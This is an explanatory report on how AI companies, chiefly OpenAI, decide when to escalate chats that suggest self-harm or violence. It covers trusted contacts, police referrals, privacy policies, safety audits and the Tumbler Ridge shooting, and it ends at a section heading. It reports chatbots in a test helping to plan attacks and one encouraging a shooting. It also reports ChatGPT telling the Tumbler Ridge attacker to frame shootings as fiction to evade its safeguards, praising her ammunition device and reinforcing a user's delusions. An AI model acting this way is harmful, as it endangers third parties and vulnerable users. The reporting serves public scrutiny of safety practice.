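# When AI Companies Report Users: Thresholds for Self-Harm and for Threats to Others

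## What does it mean to escalate a conversation, and where does the asymmetry lie?

AI chatbot companies use software to scan conversations for signs that a user is in danger or is a danger to someone else. Staff read some of the flagged conversations and, in a small number of cases, contact someone outside the company, such as a parent, a friend or the police. Escalation means passing a conversation from the software to staff, or from the company to an outsider.

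Companies treat the risk of suicide or self-harm differently from the risk of violence against a third party, meaning anyone other than the user. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published accounts of how it handles each, and the difference is easiest to see by following two users through its procedures.

### Two users on the same night

Ana and Ben are invented users, both 34. Ana writes to ChatGPT that she has been saving pills and can't see a reason to be around next week. Ben writes that a colleague made him lose his promotion, that there is a gun in his car, and that he is going to shoot the man.

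Ana gets an answer within seconds. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for self-harm, acknowledge what the person is feeling and point to professional help. In the United States it refers people to 988, the national crisis line, and in Britain to the Samaritans. Nobody at OpenAI has to read the conversation for this to happen, so giving a helpline number is not yet an escalation under the definition above.

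What happens next depends on whether Ana has named a trusted contact. Since May 2026, adult users have been able to choose another adult who agrees in advance to hear from OpenAI in a crisis. Suppose Ana named her sister, and her sister accepted. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps. Monitoring software first flags the conversation, which means it automatically marks it as a possible serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells Ana that OpenAI may notify her sister, and suggests ways she could start the conversation with her sister herself. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, with a target of under an hour. If they also think the concern may be serious, OpenAI sends the sister a short email, text or app notification. It gives the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and encourages her to check in,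 but it includes nothing Ana wrote.

If Ana had named no one, the path OpenAI describes would end with the helpline and the advice to seek help. If she were fifteen and her account were linked to a parent's, OpenAI might notify the parent after a similar review.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a different process for Ben's conversation, one that has more to do with enforcing rules. ChatGPT should refuse to help him plan anything. Meanwhile, automated tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and blocklists, may flag what he wrote. Trained reviewers then read the flagged passage along with the surrounding conversation and consider any pattern in his behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag as low risk, decide that he has broken the rules, or pass the case up for a closer look. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI disables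 the account, may ban any others he holds and tries to stop him from opening new ones, though he can appeal.

When reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further before deciding whether to contact police. It grades the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the investigation points to an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement. Ben need not have specified a target, method and time, because OpenAI says its criteria are flexible about these details. A report that a company makes to police without a legal demand is called a referral.

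Before OpenAI contacts anyone about Ana, it tells her that it may do so, and she
chose the person it would contact. OpenAI describes no such warning for Ben and no target time for reading his case, although there may be less than an hour to intervene when a man has a gun in his car.

### Four levels of response

Everything OpenAI might do about Ana or Ben falls into one of four levels, each more intrusive than the one before. A reply in the chat stays between the user and a machine. An account restriction takes something away from the user but stays between customer and company. Notice to a parent or trusted contact brings in the user's private circle, and notice to police or emergency services brings in the state. The order is rough, since some adults would probably rather have a sister told than lose an account with years of work in it.

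| Level of response | Danger to the user | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reply in the chat | Supportive answer, helpline, refusal of instructions | Refusal of instructions and of help with planning |
| 2. Restriction on the account | None described | Ban, or a temporary pause after repeated chats fixated on violence |
| 3. Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Parents of teenagers with linked accounts; an adult's trusted contact, if there is one | Parents of teenagers with linked accounts, if OpenAI deactivates the account; nobody for adults |
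| 4. Notice to police or emergency services | None, under the policy OpenAI stated in 2025 | When OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk |

The right-hand column has gained entries recently. At the end of October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that the company may pause the account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). Ending one chat is on the border between the first and second levels, while a pause is clearly a restriction. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for pauses (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

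The left-hand column is not much older. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. That history may explain part of the contrast. Planning violence breaks OpenAI's rules, and under its *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access. Ana, by contrast, has come to the company's attention as someone in distress, and there is no obvious reason to penalize her.

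### Threshold and intrusiveness

The threshold for a response is how strong the signs of danger must be before a company uses it. Intrusiveness is how far the response reaches into the user's life. The two are set separately, but people often confuse them because companies tend to raise them together.

Saying that a company "has a low threshold for suicide" means little without specifying the response. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand people who write a certain gloomy sentence will attempt suicide that week. A company could show a helpline to all thousand, which would be a very low threshold for a very mild response. It could also send police to all thousand, which would be the same threshold for a drastic response. Or it could withhold even the helpline until it was nearly certain that a person would attempt suicide, which would be a high threshold for a very mild response.

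OpenAI acts on fairly weak signs of self-harm, but its response is mild. It can use its most severe response for violence, but only when the signs are strong.

That sentence compares a helpline with a police call, so it does not mean that suicide always has the lower threshold. The pattern changes when we compare the same level of response. In the chat itself, the two dangers get much the same attention. OpenAI reported in 2026 that giving GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, short summaries of safety-relevant context improved safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Those figures measure improvement rather than final performance, but they do show work on both. Violence is the usual trigger for account restrictions. Self-harm more readily leads to notifying family, clearly so for adults and less clearly for teenagers since July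 2026.

The order reverses for referrals to police. Threats of violence can be referred if they meet a high threshold, but no amount of evidence would be enough to refer a self-harm case. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for privacy. In its April 2026 account, it again described notifying police only about harm to others. If Ana's messages became as explicit as Ben's, nothing in these published policies would lead OpenAI to request a welfare check, a visit by police or other responders to see whether she is safe.

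The common complaint that companies act on suicide but not on violence is therefore right about offers of help and mostly right about notifying family, but wrong about contacting police. Human professionals follow different rules. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) pointed out that a therapist would have to report a patient who was a danger to herself. Since the Tarasoff case in the 1970s, therapists in California have also had duties towards people whom a patient threatens.

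Each level of escalation has its own threshold, so a flagged conversation can meet the threshold for one level but not the next. Before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account but judged that her activity did not meet its standard for telling the police, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

It is hard to say how high that standard is in practice. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, users, conversations, arrests or charges. Two referrals a day looks tiny for a product of ChatGPT's size. The standard could be strict, but the figure is equally consistent with a lax standard and few dangerous users, or with reviewers who never reach most of the relevant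 chats. The last possibility deserves some weight because the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it has to read.

### Two kinds of error

A company deciding about Ana or Ben can miss a real danger or report a harmless person. If the quality of evidence stays the same, moving the threshold for reporting reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Imagine a hundred users who write roughly what Ben wrote, one of whom will attack somebody. If the company refers all hundred, police visit ninety-nine people who would have hurt no one. If it refers nobody, it misses the attacker. If it refers the ten who sound worst, it may or may not catch the attacker, and it reports at least nine harmless people either way. To reduce both errors, the company needs better information,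 which is the argument for human review. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing intent or nuance.

Misses occur on both paths and at every stage. The software may fail to flag a conversation, so no reviewer sees it, or reviewers may read it too late or misjudge it. The chat reply can also fail. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, so ChatGPT might offer a hotline at the first mention of suicide but give an answer it should have refused many messages later. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that found a failure in notices to family.

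The harm done by a false report depends mostly on the level of response. A novelist who gets a helpline number while drafting a suicide scene loses a few seconds. A mistaken message to a sister causes fright and perhaps a quarrel; OpenAI concedes that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". A mistaken report to police can do much more harm. Rijo recounts the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only what he typed and none of ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have protected a child,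 but if it was a mistake, it led to a man losing 54 days of freedom and contact with his son.

Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected several further worries that critics raised when OpenAI first disclosed its referrals. One was that armed police can make a mental health crisis deadlier. Another was swatting, in which a hoaxer poses as someone else and makes threats so that police raid that person's home. A successful attack would deliberately trigger a false report, and could harm someone who had never used ChatGPT.

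So far Ana has been a danger only to herself and Ben only to his colleague, but some people are a danger both to themselves and to others. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report of a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the Tumbler Ridge attacker also killed herself after killing others.

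Suppose Ben adds that he will turn the gun on himself afterwards. Under OpenAI's wording, an imminent and credible threat to the colleague is enough for a referral to the police, even if Ben is also suicidal. The harder case is a user who writes at length about suicide and hints only once at killing someone else too. That hint is probably too vague for a referral. The talk of suicide may be enough to alert a trusted contact, but the notice OpenAI describes would mention only self-harm, and the contact asked to check in could be the person the user hinted at killing.

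## What do AI companies say they do about each kind of danger?

OpenAI's announcements between August 2025 and October 2026 gradually established the procedures that Ana and Ben would meet today. Its competitors have published much less, and most of it describes only what they may do.

### How OpenAI's rules changed

In August 2025, in the middle of a long post about people in mental distress, OpenAI disclosed that it might report users to police. In the passage Al-Sibai quotes, OpenAI says that conversations in which a user plans to harm others go to a small team that can ban accounts. If the team finds "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". OpenAI said in the same post that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement.

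In September 2025, OpenAI launched parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and receive safety notifications in what OpenAI called "limited high-risk situations". That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. OpenAI's rule against involving police in self-harm cases has therefore had a stated exception for minors almost from the start. It is hard to tell how firm the exception is, because when OpenAI described its handling of teenagers in acute distress in April 2026, it mentioned notifying only parents.

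The rule for violence came under heavy pressure in February 2026. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and other ministers met OpenAI about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon. She said that software had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and that reviewers had considered both banning it and reporting it to police. They banned the account but did not report it because they did not see "credible and imminent planning".

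O'Leary also said that OpenAI had since adopted the more flexible criteria, which would cover Ben even if he had named no target, method or time. She added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

In the letter, O'Leary described changes made over the past several months with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, so the looser criteria were probably in use, at least in part, before the shooting. Nothing in the letter suggests that anyone had rechecked already banned accounts against these criteria. That seems a serious gap, because people already banned for violence are the ones a looser standard might catch.

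The letter also shows that OpenAI's published standard does little to determine which cases it reports. The key words were "credible and imminent" before the change and "imminent and credible" after it, yet the same conversations that did not meet the threshold in June 2025 would meet it now. The outcome depends on the criteria OpenAI uses to apply those words, which it has not published.

It is easy to say that one would report an account once everybody knows that its owner killed people. A more useful figure would be how many of the other accounts banned for violence in June 2025 OpenAI would also report to the police under the new criteria. A handful would add few police visits to people who would have hurt no one, but thousands would mean that OpenAI has accepted a great many more.

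O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, send users in distress to helplines in their own country or region, and periodically check the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. The company would also get better at spotting banned users who return. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

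In April 2026 OpenAI presented the more flexible criteria in a post for the general public, using firmer wording than before. In 2025 the company had written that it "may refer" a case to police, but now it wrote "we notify law enforcement". "Serious physical harm" had also become "harm", although the surrounding text is about planned violence. A user who compared the two versions would reasonably conclude that OpenAI had become more willing to call the police about threats to others, though a few words in a blog post are limited evidence.

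In 2026, OpenAI added self-harm measures that involve friends and family. It opened Trusted Contact to adults on 7 May and began notifying parents about eating disorders in August. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also began notifying parents about violence in July, but only when it deactivates a teenager's account. A parent can therefore learn that a teenager seems suicidal while the teenager is still using ChatGPT, but learns about violence only after OpenAI has decided to deactivate the account.

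OpenAI announced its latest changes on 30 October 2026. Besides automatically ending chats and pausing accounts, it said ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. Teenagers would also get less practical information about weapons, even if nothing suggested violent intent.

In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, cites OpenAI's claim that it had more than a billion weekly users in September. That is roughly one referral for every five million weekly users over three months.

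OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. According to Rijo, it supported this with links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer who denies the accusation against him and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida, which is serious but not obviously a violent plot. Two stories, one of them contested, are weak evidence for a claim about more than 200 referrals.

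Better evidence may come from the Community Safety Report that OpenAI has promised to publish every six months, starting in early 2027. The first edition will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymized examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to reporting referrals by country or the number of bans or chats ended. OpenAI had also loosened its criteria by February 2026, before the period the first edition covers, so unless OpenAI adds older figures, the report can't show whether the change led to more or better referrals.

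### The privacy policy behind the safety notice

Everything so far comes from posts and letters in which OpenAI explained itself. A user's formal agreement with the company is broader. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) compared 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (the maker of the chatbot Grok) to find out when each company would report a private conversation to the authorities without being asked. Three of the researchers read the documents separately and agreed on 41 of 48 judgments.

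OpenAI was the most specific of the six companies. No other company limited its reports to danger to life or physical safety, to imminent danger, or to danger to other people. Only OpenAI said that humans make the decision.

This result depends on which OpenAI document takes precedence. In its privacy policy, updated in September 2026, five months after the safety post, OpenAI keeps the right to share personal data with governments for much broader purposes, including protecting its own rights and property, dealing with breaches of its terms, and protecting the safety of "users, or the public". Cheon and colleagues gave precedence to the safety post because it deals specifically with reports to police, but OpenAI has never said which document takes precedence. If the privacy policy does, OpenAI has not limited its reports to imminent danger or to danger to others.

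Ana's protection from a police visit depends on one sentence from August 2025, which contains the word "currently". OpenAI has neither repeated that sentence in its main safety post nor withdrawn it, so Cheon and colleagues treat it as still in force. That is the most natural reading, but OpenAI could change its mind without changing its privacy policy, because the word "users" in the policy would cover Ana.

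Companies have some good reasons to keep discretion over what they report, since they can't list every danger in advance and a narrow rule may miss a real attacker. Cheon and colleagues grant this but add that companies also want to limit their liability. They point out that when OpenAI and Meta described their notices to family, they said which conversations are covered and who reviews them, and they see no reason why the companies should be vaguer about police reports. Publishing a list of decisive facts might teach some attackers what to leave out, but probably few, since anyone careful enough to study the list would probably not confide in ChatGPT at all.

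### What the other companies publish

The table shows what Cheon and colleagues found for Anthropic, Google and Meta, and one ban that Anthropic is known to have imposed. "Not covered" means that the 27 documents they reviewed don't address the point. They chose those documents to study reports to the authorities, so a company may well have rules about chat replies or bans in other documents.

| Company and danger | Reply in the chat | Restriction on the account | Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Notice to police |
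|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: danger to the user | A caring answer that points to helplines, professionals, friends or family | Not covered | Not covered | Not ruled out; may share data to prevent "serious harm to any person" |
| Anthropic: danger to others | Not covered | Has banned a user over a threat; no published threshold | Not covered | Same provision, plus a right to report at its "sole discretion"; no published threshold |
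| Google: danger to the user | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not ruled out; may share data to protect the safety of its users |
| Google: danger to others | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | May share data to protect the public; no published threshold and no named recipient |
| Meta: danger to the user | Offer of help | Not covered | Parents of teenagers, after human review | Not ruled out; may share data to protect "you or others" |
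| Meta: danger to others | Not covered | May restrict features or disable the account | Not covered | May contact police on its own assessment; no published threshold |

In the last column, OpenAI will report Ben but not Ana, whereas the other companies' wording covers both of them. Anthropic writes of harm to "any person", which includes Ana. Microsoft sometimes gives police limited information to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, and its wording doesn't specify who must be in danger. It has also reported people who seemed about to harm "themselves or someone else", but that statement concerns public posts and tips from customers, and it is unclear whether either statement applies to its chatbot, Copilot. Google lists suicide prevention and school shootings among the emergencies in which it may answer a government agency's request for data.

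Of the companies' written policies, only OpenAI's sharply distinguishes suicide from violence when it comes to contacting police. Practice may differ. Both of the reports Anthropic is known to have made to police concerned threats against others, and a broad permission to report doesn't show how often a company uses it. A suicidal user therefore can't tell from Anthropic's or Google's policies whether either company would send police to them.

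Meta has published something close to a threshold for telling parents. In July 2026 it announced alerts to parents when teenagers show signs of distress in conversations with its chatbot. A dedicated AI system looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person checks each flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta will "err on the side of caution" and tell the parent. OpenAI writes that parents "may be notified" in "rare cases", so the same ambiguous message would be more likely to lead to a parental alert on Meta's chatbot than on OpenAI's. In the documents that Cheon and colleagues compared, Meta announced no matching alert for violence.

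Users also learn less about police reports than about notices to family. None of the six companies promises to tell a user that it has reported him, even after the danger has passed. Five of them have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data, and Google and Meta say they will notify users later if an emergency prevents it at first. The same arrangement would work for reports that the companies make on their own initiative. Without it, Ben might not learn of the report until an officer came to his door, or he might never learn of it.

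Brinsa (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. The company's policies set out what it may do, but he could not find who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall short of a report. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in its two known cases.

Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno looked for that chain of decisions in what Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Baidu say on their websites about violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published their paper, *AI Accomplices?*, in November 2026. Their view is clear from the subtitle of the accompanying research project, *The Illusion of AI Responsibility and Violent Content*. It is welcome that they included Baidu, because Cheon and colleagues covered only American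 companies and left out Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters.

### Do the safeguards for suicidal teenagers work?

How well a written policy works depends on the system that carries it out. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, is the most detailed recent check of how such a system handles self-harm.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a bundle of settings, prompts and classifiers, rather than a separate model, and it turns on when OpenAI knows or suspects that a user is between 13 and 17. The institute had already run a large set of prompts through teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it made sure that its accounts were in the new mode and ran the same prompts again, bringing the total across both rounds to more than 4,000. This design is sensible, but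 it can't separate the effects of the new mode from those of other changes OpenAI made in those weeks.

The testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The parent accounts received no alerts about these new accounts. They received alerts only about accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that the alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a message is.

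Other explanations are possible. OpenAI's reviewers read a case before a parent hears of it, and they may have recognized the test accounts as tests because they were new and contained sudden, explicit disclosures. OpenAI has also argued that some dangers become clear only over many conversations. Both explanations are still worrying, because the history that the system seems to need may not exist when a teenager is in danger. A family might link accounts precisely because something has gone wrong that week, and a teenager in crisis may say so in their first message to ChatGPT.

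It is hard to call the missing alerts a broken promise, because parents were told only that notices "may" come in "rare cases." But most parents will not read the wording that closely. The institute's most important criticism is probably its worry that the new mode gives parents false confidence. A parent who expects an alert may take the lack of one as a sign that their child is fine.

The results for the chat itself were also poor. The institute counted how often ChatGPT failed to suggest professional or crisis help when a conversation called for it. It calls such a suggestion a "crisis referral", which does not mean reporting anyone to police. After the August launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four needed referrals across the mental health conditions tested. It also fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five severe harms the institute regards as red lines.

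The institute used its own judgment about which conversations warranted a suggestion of help, and another group might judge differently. But a miss rate above a quarter still matters a great deal, because giving a helpline number is the least objectionable response to suicide risk and so should have the lowest threshold.

Age detection also failed. Testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but none of those accounts switched to the teenage mode over many days of repeated testing. A teenager who lies about their age at registration can therefore miss all the teenage safeguards, including parental alerts.

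Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. The institute still rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe. The institute receives money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial independence.

Three months earlier, in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI had rejected the idea of keeping teenagers out, comparing it to telling an earlier generation to stay away from the internet until 18. The institute and OpenAI agree that access needs strong protections, but disagree about whether teenagers should wait for them. The evidence from the alerts favors the institute's view of how strong the protections were in the autumn of 2026. It doesn't settle whether teenagers would be safer without ChatGPT, since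 some of them would turn to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

### Do chatbots refuse to help plan violence?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online harm, ran the best-known test on violence with reporters from CNN. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the researchers posed as users interested in committing violence and questioned ten popular chatbots in scenarios that included school shootings, knife attacks, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist hints or the vocabulary of online misogynists, so that a chatbot could detect the user's intent.

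Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. ChatGPT supplied maps of a high school campus to a user who had shown an interest in school violence. Character.AI also encouraged violence in seven cases, including one in which it suggested using a gun on a health insurance executive.

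These results cover only part of what the companies promise. They measure the chatbot's reply, which is the lowest of the four levels, and don't show whether the company's software flagged the conversation or whether a reviewer would have banned the account. A chatbot could give a user a campus map while the software correctly flagged the conversation for human review. That would still be a bad outcome, since the user would have the map within seconds and the reviewer might not see the conversation until hours later.

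Claude discouraged the user from an attack in 76% of its responses, and often gave a suicide or crisis helpline when it refused. Giving the helpline in effect offers Ben the help that companies usually reserve for Ana, which makes sense because some attackers also intend to die.

OpenAI objected to the centre's method, which is open to dispute. The headline percentages count both a campus map and detailed advice about rifles as help, although the map may be easy to find on a school's website. Critics could also say that a few loaded exchanges with a researcher don't resemble the way real attackers use chatbots, but neither objection excuses a chatbot that helped every time.

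According to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, the tests took place in November and December 2025 and produced 720 responses across 18 scenarios. That is 72 responses for each chatbot if the researchers spread them evenly, so the gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is about two answers. The age of the figures is a stronger reason for caution. They are a fair record of late 2025 but a poor guide to what the same companies' chatbots would do a year later, because the companies have changed their products since. MobileSyrup reported that Meta told CNN it had put in a fix, Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's answers, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models.

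A newer audit suggests that the companies still differ, though they don't always rank in the same order. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's chatbot in May and June 2026, in long conversations about the kinds of harm that Canada's online safety law addresses. In about one in three attempts, the chatbot produced harmful content or helped to produce it. When the researchers put the same request to all four, Gemini supplied the harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between. The audit covered several harms besides violence, so its overall rate can't be compared with the centre's percentages. Meta's result is still consistent with its claim to have fixed something.

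On 3 December 2026, the coalition Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to ask for stronger safeguards against the use of chatbots to plan gun violence. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) cites as background AI chats linked to the mass shooting in Canada and to suicides in Florida and Texas. The companies handle suicide and violence through separate procedures, but for prosecutors who work on guns, both are possible outcomes of the same gun purchase.

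None of these tests checked whether companies report users to the police. Researchers can pose as a suicidal teenager and wait for an alert, which at worst wastes a reviewer's time. Testing police referrals by threatening a massacre would be irresponsible, because a successful test would send armed police to someone's address on a false report. Outsiders can therefore judge police referrals, the most intrusive response, only from the companies' own figures and from cases that reach the press or the courts.

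## What happened in the known cases?

Eight cases are public in enough detail to trace at least part of what happened between a user's messages and the company's response. In five, people died, and no one has shown that the company had alerted the police. In the other three, a company reported the user and nobody died.

The evidence is uneven. OpenAI has confirmed the main facts of its handling of Tumbler Ridge, and one of the reported users pleaded guilty. Much of the rest comes from complaints, the documents plaintiffs file to start a lawsuit. A complaint gives one side's account before any court has tested it, and the plaintiff's lawyers pick the chat excerpts that help their client.

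### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations and staff read them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Some saw the conversations as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

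O'Leary's letter confirms the flag, the review and the ban, but the size of the group and the disagreement within it come from the Journal's reporting. If that reporting is right, some of the people who read the messages at the time wanted to call the police, so the criticism of OpenAI's decision isn't only hindsight.

The families suing OpenAI allege that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", OPB reports. That allegation and O'Leary's statement that reviewers found no credible and imminent planning may both be true, because a label that covers both activity and planning could apply to a user who had written no plan.

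OpenAI has defended its high bar for reporting users by arguing that wider reporting would also cause harm. It told the Globe and Mail that officers who turned up unannounced could cause a young person "distress". That remark appears in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), an advertisement by a law firm that sues OpenAI on behalf of bereaved families. The firm asks whether OpenAI weighed the risk of staying silent as carefully as the risk of reporting too much, which is a fair question even though the firm stands to gain from asking it.

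After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it didn't know.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, killed five students and an educational assistant, and shot herself. About two dozen other people were injured. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. OpenAI also gave them the second account.

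In April Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to a news report that Edelson reposted. British Columbia also sued. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history.

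Much of that history should soon be public. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered it released on 8 December, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She held back the conversations about making explosives and other weapons, and told the two sides to propose how to seal them narrowly. OpenAI had asked her to seal all the logs, citing the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. The judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it.

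Until then, the fullest account of the conversations is in two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, the second of which relies on several unnamed sources. According to the articles, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar that she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. It also called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested improvements to it. If the articles are accurate, ChatGPT's responses were a problem well before anyone debated calling the police.

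The judge also said the user at the centre of the lawsuits had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems. That makes the case less purely about violence than the debate about it suggests. In June 2025 OpenAI could answer her, ban her or call the police, but it had no procedure for telling a parent that she might harm herself or others. It is painful to guess whether a notice to her mother would have helped, because her mother was one of the first two people she killed.

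### Would a report in June 2025 have prevented the attack?

Lior (2026) notes in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that Eby has suggested OpenAI may have had a chance to prevent the shooting. Whether it did depends largely on what the police would have done with a report, and they already knew a good deal about Van Rootselaar.

Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's commanding officer in British Columbia, said that officers had gone to the home several times over concerns about mental health and self-harm, according to Q107's *Father of Tumbler Ridge school shooter issues statement*. DW adds that they had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act and she had gone to hospital for assessment. They had also taken guns from the home about two years before the attack. The lawful owner asked for them back, and Global News (2026) reports that a court granted the request.

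The police had a file on self-harm and OpenAI had her conversations about shooting people, but neither could see what the other had. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. Her messages may have looked to an OpenAI reviewer like those of many other people with violent fantasies, but they would probably have looked much worse to an officer who had taken guns out of the house.

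This is the best reason to think a report could have mattered. It would have reached people who could consider the messages alongside the rest of her history. Canada also has "red flag" laws, which allow the removal of guns when someone's mental health is a concern, so the police might have been able to act without charging her.

The same history also gives reason to doubt that a report would have prevented the attack. A report would most likely have led to a visit, a psychiatric assessment or a seizure of guns, and the police had already tried all of these. Seizing the same guns again would not have been enough because, according to McDonald, officers had never seized either of the two firearms believed to have been used. One was a shotgun that police found among other guns at the house, and in February they did not know where the main gun used at the school had come from, CTV News reported.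 A search in the summer of 2025 would have helped only if those guns were already in the house, officers had found grounds to remove them, and the guns had stayed out of the house for the eight months until the attack.

A report would probably have improved the odds of stopping the attack, though perhaps not by much. If, for illustration, it had a one in ten chance of preventing the eight deaths, it would have saved 0.8 lives on average and required one more police visit to a house that officers already knew. Anyone who knew that she was going to attack would have reported her.

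OpenAI did not know that. If only one in a thousand users who wrote such things went on to kill, the same calculation gives 0.0008 lives saved per report. The one in a thousand is also invented, but the argument about June 2025 depends far more on the true rate than on how terrible the outcome was. OpenAI has published nothing that would help anyone estimate that rate.

The second account may have given OpenAI a better opportunity to report the user. After the June ban, the company could no longer see what she wrote on the first account, though she had worried its own staff, and she was free to return under another. Had OpenAI recognized her, it would have had to decide again whether to report her, this time closer to the attack and with evidence that a ban had not deterred her. The second account's logs may show whether she wrote anything that would have met even the old standard for reporting.

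### Adam Raine and the Florida State University shooting

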